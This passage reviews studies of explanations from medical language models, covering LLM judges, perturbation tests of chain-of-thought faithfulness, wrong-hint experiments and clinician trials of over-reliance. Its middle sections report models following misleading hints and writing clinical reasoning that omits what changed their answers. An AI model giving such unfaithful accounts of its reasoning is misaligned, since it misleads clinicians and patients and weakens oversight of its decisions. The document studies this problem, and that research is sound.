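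Lin and colleagues used these measures to test whether ClinMPO helped with other tasks. For turning conversations into clinical notes, ClinMPO raised ROUGE-1 from 0.442 to 0.482 and BERTScore from 0.652 to 0.666, so the trained model's notes resembled the reference notes more closely. But they acknowledge that such scores don't directly measure whether a text is factually complete or clinically useful.

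Overlap scores can also seem to track accuracy for a trivial reason, as with the overlap between Metzner and colleagues' highlights and their model's attention. The reference explanation is for the correct diagnosis, so an explanation for a different diagnosis will usually share fewer words with it.

A language model can act as a judge without a reference text, at far lower cost than a clinician. Jiang and colleagues cite an audit of 21 such judges, covering about half a million judgements, in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than agreement corrected for chance. Some judges gave the same verdict when asked again but strongly favoured the answer in a particular position, first or second. Swapping the order of the answers would reveal this bias, but repeating the judgement would not.

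ClinRM is a judge of this kind, and Lin and colleagues tested it against their three clinicians on the same 521 pairs of responses. Where both ClinRM and the clinicians had a preference, they agreed on all 152 pairs for clarity, on 97% for organisation and on 72% for content. ClinRM was therefore least reliable on content, which matters most for a diagnosis. Its agreement with the clinicians on clarity may also help explain why clarity improved so consistently in training.

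Even 72% may overstate how well ClinRM can recognise better medical content. Each pair contained one response from before training and one from after. The clinicians gave the later response a better content score on 48.9% of the questions and a worse one on 22.3%. A judge that always chose the later response would therefore have been right on about 69% of the questions where the content scores differed. ClinRM had also supplied the reward for training the later responses, so it was likely to score them higher. During training, ClinRM has to rank several responses from the same model, and testing it on such groups would show more clearly whether it can identify the ones with better medical content.

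## Perturbation tests: does the explanation reflect how the model decided?

Establishing whether an explanation is faithful to how the model decided takes an experiment, because experts' ratings can't show it. When highlighted words serve as the explanation, researchers delete those words and run the model again. With written explanations, they can also change the patient's details, edit the reasoning text before the model finishes it, or add a misleading hint. If a hint changes the answer, the explanation should mention the hint.

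Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, list four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the text must include every important influence, and the reasoning must be sound. No single test covers all four. Giving the model a misleading hint can expose an influence that the text leaves out. But researchers may have to examine the model's internal computations to detect that it used a memorised shortcut while writing coherent reasoning beside it. In a sample of recent papers on chain of thought, Barez and colleagues estimate that 14 of the 35 medical papers relied on the text to interpret the model.

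### From acute to chronic mountain sickness

In one example from *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small general language model, which of four drugs prevents acute mountain sickness. The model reasoned that the condition was acute mountain sickness and correctly chose acetazolamide. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question, the model's reasoning still described the condition as acute mountain sickness, and it chose acetazolamide again.

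We can't conclude much from the unchanged answer, because acetazolamide may still be the best of the four options. The reasoning is more revealing because it describes a condition that is no longer in the question.

Xu and colleagues ran tests of this kind on 14 models, using questions from four medical benchmarks and generating about 364,000 responses. Some edits reversed the severity of a condition or negated a finding, such as changing "reports fever" to "does not report fever". Others changed the patient's sex, or changed the patient's age from child to elderly. For 11 models whose reasoning they had saved, the researchers checked whether the new reasoning mentioned the changed detail and whether the answer changed. The table covers 10,615 edits.

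| | Same answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the changed detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues treat the 72.9% as their main measure of how detached the reasoning is from the question. They call such reasoning decorative, meaning it doesn't determine the answer, though they accept that it might still help a reader check it. The figure excludes the study's three commercial models because the researchers had stored only those models' answers.

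### What the 72.9% can show

Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions. For 98.5% of these, both judged either that the original answer still held or that the question had become ambiguous. A good doctor would therefore usually have kept the same answer too, so the only evidence against the models is in their reasoning text.

That argument depends on how reliably the researchers could tell whether a text reflected an edit. They searched for the new word, a method that could miss a paraphrase such as "a longer disease course" for "chronic". One of the researchers checked a sample by hand, and the published error rates imply that only 1 of 47 texts counted as silent had reflected the edit. When a language model judged the texts by meaning instead of wording, the figure was 74.3%, so the scoring method makes little difference overall.

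A more serious objection is that an explanation doesn't have to mention every detail. Suppose a question asks which nerve a wrist fracture has damaged, and the edit changes the patient's age from 45 to 75. A good explanation would name the nerve and leave out the age, before and after the edit, but Xu and colleagues' measure would count this as detached reasoning. The mountain sickness example is more convincing because the original explanation called the condition acute and the new one repeated the word. Counting only edits to details that the original reasoning cited would give a fairer figure, and probably a lower one.

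The 16.6% is arguably better evidence of unfaithful explanations. In these cases, the answer changed when the edit was the only change to the input. Chance played almost no part, because the researchers had the models always choose the most likely next token. Yet the reasoning did not mention the edited detail in any of these cases, which made up about 85% of all changed answers. A clinician comparing the two explanations would see an argument for each answer but no sign of what had caused the change.

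Some of these changes could also harm patients. The clinicians rated 75 changed answers, and both judged 10 of them harmful. In one, changing the patient's demographic details made the answer non-urgent for a case resembling sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

### Editing the reasoning instead of the question

Xu and colleagues also kept the question unchanged and damaged the model's reasoning by cutting it in half, deleting a step, changing a number, swapping two steps or inserting an irrelevant sentence. They then had the model continue from the damaged text. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models, and it rose slightly for seven.

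The test does not establish that the models ignored their own reasoning, because the model still had the full question and could write the missing half again or solve the problem afresh. Many of the edits were also mild. For example, the rule for changing a number could pick any number in the text, even the 2 in "Step 2". Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, if as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

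In a third test, the researchers compared answers given after written reasoning with answers given directly. The median change in accuracy among open models was −0.4 points, but reasoning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 12.1 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 10.7. Xu and colleagues take the lack of benefit as further evidence that the reasoning is decorative. But the reasoning evidently did affect these two models' answers, since text with no influence on them could not have made them worse.

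Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) tested the influence of reasoning text more directly in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*. They added a misleading sentence to medical questions and collected 40 cases in which a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose the wrong answer that the sentence supported but didn't mention the sentence in its reasoning. They then cut off each piece of reasoning at various points, attached the part before the cut to the question without the misleading sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times.

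The model became more likely to choose the wrong answer as the borrowed text got longer. The wrong answer typically reached a probability of one half about a third of the way through the text when the misleading sentence was a false clinical claim, and almost three quarters of the way through when it merely asserted an answer. The reasoning was therefore an incomplete explanation, because it never mentioned the misleading sentence, but it still passed that sentence's influence on to the answer. The sample is small and comes from one model, and the researchers chose cases in which the misleading sentence had a clear effect.

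### Removing the evidence that a model quotes

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models, all of which now have successors, on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered in up to five steps and had to quote the words in the question that supported each step. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with "REDACTED" in the question and asked again. This removed the evidence for a step, although they describe it as removing the step itself. They also tested the models with a hint at the end of the prompt that named a wrong option as the correct answer.

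| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original questions | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Accuracy with one quotation removed | 90% | 78% | 84% |
| Steps whose removal changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Wrong hints followed | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanations that acknowledged the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

(The paper's text gives a drop of only one point for Claude when a quotation is removed, but the eight points in its results table fit the other figures.)

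Removing a step's evidence made a difference for only about one step in ten. One of the researchers' examples suggests why this could happen even with a faithful explanation. A baby has pale skin, silver hair, repeated bacterial infections and unusual white blood cells, which together indicate Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. The model quoted "recurrent bacterial infections" as evidence. With those words removed, the next sentence still mentioned several hospital stays for bacterial infections, and the hair and blood cells still pointed to the same diagnosis. A doctor who had used all of these clues would also have kept the diagnosis after losing one.

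Removing a quotation lowered ChatGPT-5's accuracy because it spoiled more right answers than it corrected wrong ones. Removals corrected 31% of wrong answers and spoiled only 5% of right ones, but the model had just 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones. That works out to about 2.5 corrections and 4.6 spoiled answers per 100 questions. The same holds for the other two models. Afolabi and colleagues put more weight on the two rates and conclude that removals helped more often than they harmed. The rates show instead that wrong answers were easier to change than right ones.

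### Wrong hints

The hint results are stronger evidence that an explanation can omit what influenced the answer. A one-sentence hint lowered accuracy to between 13% and 26%, and ChatGPT-5 and Gemini never acknowledged it in their explanations. A reader would have seen a clinical argument for a wrong answer that the model usually wouldn't have given without the hint. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of its explanations, but followed it about as often when it acknowledged it (80.4%) as when it didn't (79.6%).

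Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that models trained to follow instructions naturally tend to accept what the user tells them. Barez and colleagues, citing other research, caution that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness, because a model might consider the hint and then find real evidence for the same option. A clinician who typed the hint herself also knows it is there, so the danger is greater when the hint is buried in the record, for example as an old misdiagnosis copied from note to note.

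Omitting a cue from an explanation is a fault only if the cue affected the answer. Afolabi and colleagues also gave the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, to test whether this would bias them toward B. None of the explanations mentioned the answer's position, but this was not a fault because the models almost never chose B when it was wrong.

The low rates of acknowledgement also depend on which text the researchers read. Many recent models write a long chain of thought, often hidden from the user, and then a short response. Afolabi and colleagues examined only the explanation in the response, which the prompt limited to two to four sentences. Linzmayer and Elhadad compared both texts and found that models disclosed the misleading sentence in the chain of thought in 81% to 98% of cases and in the response in 7% to 90%, depending on the model and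 the type of sentence.

Linzmayer and Elhadad had another language model look for decisions that a misleading sentence had corrupted. With guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of them from one model's full chain of thought, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it never caught more than 32% from responses alone. Companies that sell the leading models usually withhold the full chain of thought, so clinicians typically have only the less informative text.

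### Physicians' ratings and other people's trust

Patients use these models too, and they have less medical knowledge to help them judge an explanation. Afolabi and colleagues had the three models answer 30 health questions from an online forum. Five physicians rated the answers for medical accuracy, logical consistency and other qualities, and ten people without medical training rated how trustworthy the answers seemed.

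The physicians rated ChatGPT-5's medical accuracy at 4.03 out of 5 on average, Claude's at 3.65 and Gemini's at 3.49. Lay readers' trust ratings differed much less, at 3.98, 3.91 and 3.83 respectively. Within each model's answers, lay trust was almost unrelated to physicians' accuracy ratings for ChatGPT-5 (correlation 0.03), weakly related for Claude (0.12) and moderately related for Gemini (0.47). Trust correlated more strongly with logical consistency than with accuracy for ChatGPT-5 (0.50), but about equally with both for Claude (0.11) and Gemini (0.45).

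These correlations measure agreement between the two groups, not faithfulness, and they probably understate that agreement because the ratings were noisy. The average rating had a reliability of only about 0.5 in each group, so even two groups with identical underlying opinions would show a correlation of only about 0.5. Gemini's 0.47 is therefore close to the most one could expect, but noise can't easily account for ChatGPT-5's 0.03.

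### Are explanations for wrong answers more faithful?

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six models 150 licensing-exam questions and had each model name the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then removed the concepts from the question one at a time and counted how often the answer changed. Removing a cited concept changed the answer 21.2% of the time when the original answer was correct and 39.8% of the time when it was incorrect.

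Bolla and colleagues call this a correctness paradox. They suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language. If so, explanations would be least faithful where the model is most accurate.

The results also fit a much less surprising account, in which correct answers tend to have several clues supporting them and wrong answers often win by a small margin. Suppose each clue adds one point to the score of the answer it supports, and the model chooses the answer with the highest score. Removing a clue that supports the chosen answer would cut a three-point lead to two and leave the answer unchanged, but it would erase a half-point lead and change the answer. The model used the clue the same way in both cases. The number of changed answers therefore depends on how close the decisions were as well as on whether the model relied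 on the clue.

Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the removal. Bolla and colleagues asked each unedited question ten times, using a setting that lets the model's choice of words vary. The less consistent a model's answers were, the more often they changed when a concept was removed (the correlation between consistency and rate of change was −0.47). If a model chooses one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, two runs on the same question will disagree 42% of the time, compared with 9.5% for a 95% to 5% split. So if the removal test used the same setting, unstable answers would have looked more faithful even if removing the concepts had no effect.

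One of the paper's examples adds to this doubt. A model cites five concepts for a newborn with a heart defect and a cleft palate, including DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. Both are conclusions the model drew, and neither appears in the paper's summary of the case. Yet the example lists both as concepts whose removal changed the answer, and it is unclear what the researchers could have removed.

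### What control deletions would show

A control deletion removes a detail that the model did not cite but that is about as long as the one it cited. If this changes the answer as often as deleting the cited concept does, the cited concept had no special role. Bolla and colleagues ran no such controls, but they reworded each question three times, intending to keep its content the same. The table compares how often the answer changed after deletion of the cited concept and after rewording.

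| Model | Cited concept removed | Question reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion parameters) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, harmless rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing evidence that the model had called important. Rewording is only a rough control, because it changes more of the question than deleting a phrase does, and the language model that did the rewording may have dropped some details. But it suggests that much of what the removal test measured was instability. The results for DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma look more like reliance on the cited concepts.

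Proper controls could reverse the paradox. Suppose removing an uncited detail changed 3% of correct answers and 35% of incorrect ones. The cited concepts would then account for about 18 percentage points of the change in correct answers but only 5 in incorrect ones, so explanations for correct answers would be the more faithful. If removing an uncited detail changed 5% of both, the figures would be 16 and 35 points, and Bolla and colleagues would have a much stronger case. Removing all the cited concepts together would help when the evidence is redundant, and recording how far the answer's probability falls would reveal effects too small to change the answer.

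Xu and colleagues also tested harmless edits, such as adding a sentence about the patient's coffee drinking. These changed answers almost as often as meaningful edits to the question or the reasoning did. For Mistral-7B, harmless edits changed about 20% of answers and meaningful edits changed 22%.

Instability may be a useful warning of a wrong answer even if it isn't evidence about faithfulness. Wrong answers changed more easily than right ones in experiments by Bolla and colleagues and by Afolabi and colleagues. Among the six models Bolla and colleagues tested, the most accurate was also the most consistent, and the least accurate was the least consistent. They reasonably warn against treating consistency as a sign of sound reasoning, but it could still be a sign of a correct answer. A hospital could run a model several times on slightly different versions of a record and flag cases in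 which the diagnosis changes, without showing anyone an explanation.

### When written reasoning lowers accuracy

Exam questions are short and tidy compared with hospital records. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 language models on 87 tasks based on real clinical text in nine languages. The tasks included diagnosis, extracting information, assigning codes and summarising. Each model did every task twice, once giving only the answer and once reasoning step by step first.

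Written reasoning lowered the average scores of 82 models. The best models had modest losses, with Gemini 2.5 Flash falling from 44.8 to 43.3 out of 100 and GPT-4o from 44.2 to 40.7. In relative terms, the strongest fifth of the models lost 5.8% on average and the weakest fifth lost 9.9%. The 13 models that improved gained between 0.1 and 2.2 points. The researchers also tried four other wordings of the instructions on four models and again found losses.

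In four models that Wu and colleagues examined closely, scores with reasoning fell further below direct-answer scores on the same records as the reasoning got longer. Errors may accumulate over long reasoning, but models may also write more about records they are already misinterpreting. Laboratory abbreviations and numbers were more common in the reasoning before wrong answers, while names of diseases and treatments were more common before right ones.

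The researchers measured how many of the medical concepts in a record also appeared in the model's reasoning. When more of them appeared, answers were more accurate and written reasoning lowered accuracy less. Direct answers to the same records, given without written reasoning, were also more accurate, so the pattern is partly due to some records being easier. A clinician could make a similar check by looking for the record's main findings in the explanation.

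A language model also checked the reasoning on three difficult hospital tasks for errors. It found unsupported or false claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's explanations and 23% to 28% of those from three other models. Wu and colleagues don't report these rates separately for right and wrong answers.

The study compares prompting methods, not training methods, but its result resembles that of the dementia experiment, in which models predicted better when they gave the label before the rationale. It also conflicts with any general claim that written reasoning doesn't affect the answer, unless most of the drop in performance came from answers in the wrong format. Some of the models, including DeepSeek R1, normally write a chain of thought whatever the prompt asks for, so for them the comparison shows only the effect of asking for additional reasoning.

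### Did training on medical reasoning help?

HuatuoGPT-o1 is the clearest example in these studies of a model trained to write medical reasoning. Xu and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter version, along with Llama-3.1-8B, a general model of the same size. By their keyword rule, 79.5% of edits left both HuatuoGPT-o1's reasoning and its answer unchanged, compared with 71.9% for Llama. When a language model judged the texts by meaning, the order reversed, with 70.9% for HuatuoGPT-o1 and 77.7% for Llama. HuatuoGPT-o1 apparently paraphrased new details more often, and it is unclear whether its reasoning was more faithful than Llama's.

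A version of DeepSeek R1 trained on general reasoning had a much lower rate, about 50% by either method. This was mainly because its answers changed more often without any mention of the edit, which happened after 35.8% of edits, so a low rate is not necessarily good.

In Wu and colleagues' study, written reasoning lowered the scores of 16 of the 19 medical models, about the same proportion as among the general models. The 16 included all four versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, whose scores fell by between 1.5 and 3.4 points. Most of the medical models had learned from medical texts or exam questions, which is different from learning to justify a diagnosis.

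None of these studies reports using a model trained on rationales that clinicians wrote or highlighted. They show that medical language models often leave out some of what influenced them, but not whether training on rationales makes this better or worse. To find out, researchers could train models on the same records with and without rationales. They could then remove findings from new records, some cited in the model's explanation and some not, and compare the effects on the predicted diagnosis.

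## Experiments with clinicians: do explanations help them catch errors?

An explanation that omits what influenced the model could still help a clinician if it makes her more likely to accept the model's correct diagnoses or reject its wrong ones. To test this, researchers have to give clinicians both correct and wrong advice, with and without explanations, and count how often the clinicians accept the advice in each case.

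### Why average accuracy is not enough

Clinicians can become more accurate on average while getting worse at catching a model's errors. In a hypothetical example, a model diagnoses 850 of 1,000 patients correctly, and two developers write different explanations for the same diagnoses.

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses accepted (of 850) | 680 (80%) | 765 (90%) | 765 (90%) |
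| Wrong diagnoses accepted (of 150) | 60 (40%) | 45 (30%) | 90 (60%) |

Explanation A helps clinicians tell right diagnoses from wrong ones, while explanation B makes them trust both more. With B, clinicians still gain 85 right answers and lose at most 30, so their accuracy rises by at least 5.5 percentage points. If a study reported only accuracy, B would look like a success, even though over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) rose by half.

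Some experiments can't detect over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases where the advice was correct, so any increase in acceptance looked like an improvement. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend that future studies also test wrong advice.

Experiments that do include wrong advice need to be large, because a good model seldom errs. Suppose that researchers want to detect a rise from 30% to 40% in the acceptance of wrong advice, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. The number of wrong-advice assessments they need in each group is roughly

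$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.3\times0.7+0.4\times0.6)}{(0.4-0.3)^2} \approx 353$$

If the model is right 80% of the time, this requires somewhat more than 88 clinicians per group, each assessing 20 cases, because one clinician's answers tend to resemble each other. Researchers could recruit fewer clinicians by including a larger share of wrong advice, but clinicians might notice and stop trusting the model.

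### Doctors agree more with explained diagnoses

Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023), in *Deciphering Diagnoses*, gave three experienced doctors 500 diagnoses from Russian medical records, each with the patient's complaints and an explanation. They had generated the explanations by giving GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, the diagnosis and asking why the complaints fitted it, so these were label-conditioned rationales. The doctors judged whether each diagnosis was a valid hypothesis, and later judged 473 of the same cases without explanations.

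All three doctors accepted more diagnoses when they had an explanation: 426 versus 399, 397 versus 378, and 455 versus 414. The first doctor accepted 38 diagnoses only with the explanation and 11 only without it. All three did the round with explanations first. If they remembered any explanations in the second round, the true effect could be larger, but they may also have become stricter over time, which would make it smaller.

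The study doesn't show whether the extra agreement was with right or wrong diagnoses. A classifier given only the complaints also produced a second diagnosis for each patient, which matched the recorded one in just 131 of 500 cases. GPT-3.5 explained the classifier's diagnoses too, and the doctors accepted them even more often than the recorded ones. The first doctor accepted both diagnoses for 422 patients, so for at least 291 patients he accepted two different diagnoses. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a few complaints can fit several conditions and some of the diagnoses may have been closely related. But his acceptance of an explained diagnosis was weak evidence that it was the right one.

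The doctors also missed errors in the explanations. When all three agreed with the recorded diagnosis, at least one found a fault in 30% of the explanations, but two or more did so in only 5%. One of the researchers, who had medical training, re-examined 40 explanations that at least two doctors had flagged and found invented symptoms in 24. The doctors' comments mentioned invented symptoms in only 12. These should have been among the easier faults to catch, because a reader can check the symptoms against the list of complaints.

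### Heatmaps that exposed a bias

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, built deliberately biased models to test the effect of wrong advice. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see the models' predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. Each clinician read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. According to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), six of the cases came with a prediction. Standard models made three of these predictions, and biased models made the other three.

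Without help, the clinicians' diagnoses were correct about 73% of the time. Healthcare Dive reports that a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when clinicians also saw an explanation based on the chest X-ray. A biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased model's predictions recovered 2.3 of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

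The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased models' explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Like the clinic's name in the lung cancer example, these explanations should have exposed the models' shortcuts, but they made little difference.

One reason may be that a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not which feature the model used there. A clinician who sees colour over the ribs may not realise that the model used bone density, or know that a model could use bone density as a stand-in for age. A written statement that the model had relied on bone density might have been easier to reject, but the experiment tested only image explanations.

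Clinicians who saw explanations did slightly better than those who didn't, so the experiment also doesn't support the fear that explanations make biased advice more persuasive. The heatmaps seem to have had little effect either way. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a similar result in a study of brain scans, where 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, 15.7% of the total, as having a low risk of bias.

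The way a model words its advice may matter more than a heatmap. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians whether to send medical help or the police to men in a mental health crisis. Some received advice from a model biased towards sending the police to African-American and Muslim men. When this model recommended an action ("you should call for police help"), the odds that clinicians chose the police were about 1.5 times as high for these men as for others. When it only flagged a risk of violence, the clinicians showed no clear bias. They still paid some attention to flags from an unbiased model, so the milder wording didn't make the advice useless. The task was not diagnosis and the models gave no explanations, but a developer could easily test the same change of wording in a diagnostic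 tool.

### Step-by-step explanations and lists of diagnoses

Written explanations did better in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave them all the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from options. One group had no AI, and the other three had advice from GPT-4 in different formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

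The table shows how often the radiologists' own diagnosis matched the model's. For lists, it counts the first diagnosis. Ranges appear where the figure depended on whether the explanation was correct.

| Format | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
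| List of five | 65% | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the step-by-step group was significantly more accurate than the group without AI. It also beat the diagnosis-only group by 7.2 points and the list group by 9.7.

Radiologists who were given a list followed a wrong first diagnosis strikingly often. In three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first choice was wrong, the correct diagnosis was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. This could explain the errors when the list omitted the correct diagnosis, but not why radiologists chose the first option when the second was correct. They may have taken the ranking to show how likely each diagnosis was, although GPT-4 had not calculated any probabilities.

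Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only when step-by-step explanations are compared with lists. Radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation followed wrong advice about as rarely as those who read a step-by-step explanation. Step-by-step explanations therefore did better than a bare diagnosis mainly because radiologists accepted correct advice a little more often and GPT-4 gave correct advice more often when it had to reason step by step.

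The model's accuracy differed by only one case, but one case in 20 can change a group's average accuracy by up to five points. The researchers tried to remove the effect of this difference by comparing the groups only on cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either correct in all three formats or incorrect in all three. On these cases, the groups' accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with lists and 89.6% with a diagnosis only, and the step-by-step advantage was no longer significant.

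This comparison shows only that the formats work about equally well when the model is right, because it includes no errors for a radiologist to catch. The percentages fit a set of just eight cases, and the model must have been right on all of them. The list group followed wrong advice at least 63% of the time, so it could not have reached 95.8% if even one case had involved wrong advice. A separate statistical analysis that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct still favoured the step-by-step format, but with so few cases it is hard to separate the effect of the format from the effect of which cases GPT-4 got wrong.

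The evidence on wrong advice is also limited. GPT-4's step-by-step diagnosis was wrong in four cases, so the 30% comes from 23 radiologists' answers to four questions. A different four cases might have produced quite a different figure.

Errors in the step-by-step explanations had surprisingly little effect on radiologists. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94.0% if it contained an error. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, an error should have made them more doubtful. They may have judged the diagnosis from the image and used the explanation mostly as a reminder of what to look for, which would still be useful. In the other two formats, a faulty explanation lowered acceptance of a right diagnosis by 9 and 13 percentage points.

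GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists. As in the melanoma experiments, some of the gain could have come from the radiologists deferring to the model more.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

A citation is a kind of explanation that clinicians can look up. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook to answer a question, then shows the passages it used. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

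Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 answers, 110 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. CORA's answer was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases. No group saw CORA's answer without citations, and no group simply thought about the question a second time, so some of the improvement may not be due to the citations.

Physicians found supporting citations more often for CORA's right answers than for its wrong ones. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and for 80.2% of the questions, at least two found a citation that supported CORA's answer. CORA was right on 92.9% of those questions and 65.8% of the others, so about 85% of its right answers appeared supported, compared with about 46% of its wrong ones. The raters didn't know the correct answers, so hindsight can't explain the difference, though it may have affected the expert ratings of GPT-4V's explanations.

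Apparent support was therefore a useful sign of a right answer. But the physicians relied on it heavily, and 11 of roughly 24 wrong answers also had apparent support. The next table covers the 219 decisions where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| | Physician judged a citation supportive | Physician judged no citation supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
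| CORA wrong: physician kept her own right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians were much more willing to correct their own mistakes, but they also gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how often the model is right when the two disagree. Let $q$ be that share. If apparent support caused these differences, it would improve accuracy when

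$$q\,(0.769-0.340) > (1-q)\,(0.920-0.348)$$

The left side is the gain from adopting more right answers, and the right side is the loss from abandoning more right answers. They are equal at $q = 0.572/(0.429+0.572)$, or about 57%. CORA was right in 171 of the 219 disagreements (78%), so on these figures supportive citations would do more good than harm.

The break-even point is imprecise because CORA was wrong in so few of the disagreements. Moving the two resistance rates to opposite ends of their margins of error lowers it to 38% or raises it to 66%. It also treats all errors as equal. A hospital might consider it worse for a physician to give up a right diagnosis because of the model than to keep a wrong one. If the hospital counted the first kind of error three times as heavily, the break-even point would be 80%, and CORA would fall just short of it.

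A bigger problem is that Chanda and colleagues did not randomise the citations. Every physician saw citations with every answer and judged whether they supported it after seeing the answer. A physician who found CORA's answer convincing for other reasons may therefore have read the passages more generously. In that case, her change of mind would explain her rating of the citations, rather than result from it. The 57% is best read as a description of how these physicians behaved, since removing the citations might not change their decisions as the formula assumes. The researchers recommend experiments that pair right and wrong answers with passages that truly support them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages at all.

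They do cite an experiment that suggests a causal effect. Non-experts reported trusting a language model's answers more when the answers came with citations, even random ones. But people who report more trust won't necessarily abandon a correct diagnosis.

The physicians also made too little use of CORA. In the 219 disagreements, their final answer was right 64% of the time, while always siding with CORA would have been right 78% of the time. A clinician who could reliably tell good advice from bad would do better than the model alone, because she would keep its right answers and replace some of its wrong ones. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reviews three randomised trials of physicians using language models. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. In the other two, physicians who used a model did better than those with ordinary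 resources but not reliably better than the model alone.

Warning physicians about errors may not be enough to keep them from relying too much on AI. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which a language model's flawed suggestions lowered physicians' accuracy even though the physicians had been trained in AI literacy.

### Faulty reasons for an insulin dose

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, changed the explanation but kept the advice the same. Their model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, which is treatment rather than diagnosis. The explanation lists the ten items in the patient's record that contributed most to the recommendation, such as a recent blood glucose reading or an earlier dose, and shows whether each raised or lowered the recommended dose.

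Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients, first alone, then with the model's dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. At least a week passed between rounds. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 with the model's dose, and 0.89 with the explanation too. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. Average confidence rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and then to 8.49 out of ten. As in the melanoma experiments, the explanations affected clinicians' confidence more clearly than their accuracy.

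For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the explanation so that it attached contributions to the wrong items, and experts checked that the result made no medical sense. The clinicians didn't know the explanations had been shuffled. The benefit of the model's help shrank and in some cases reversed, most of all for the four junior clinicians.

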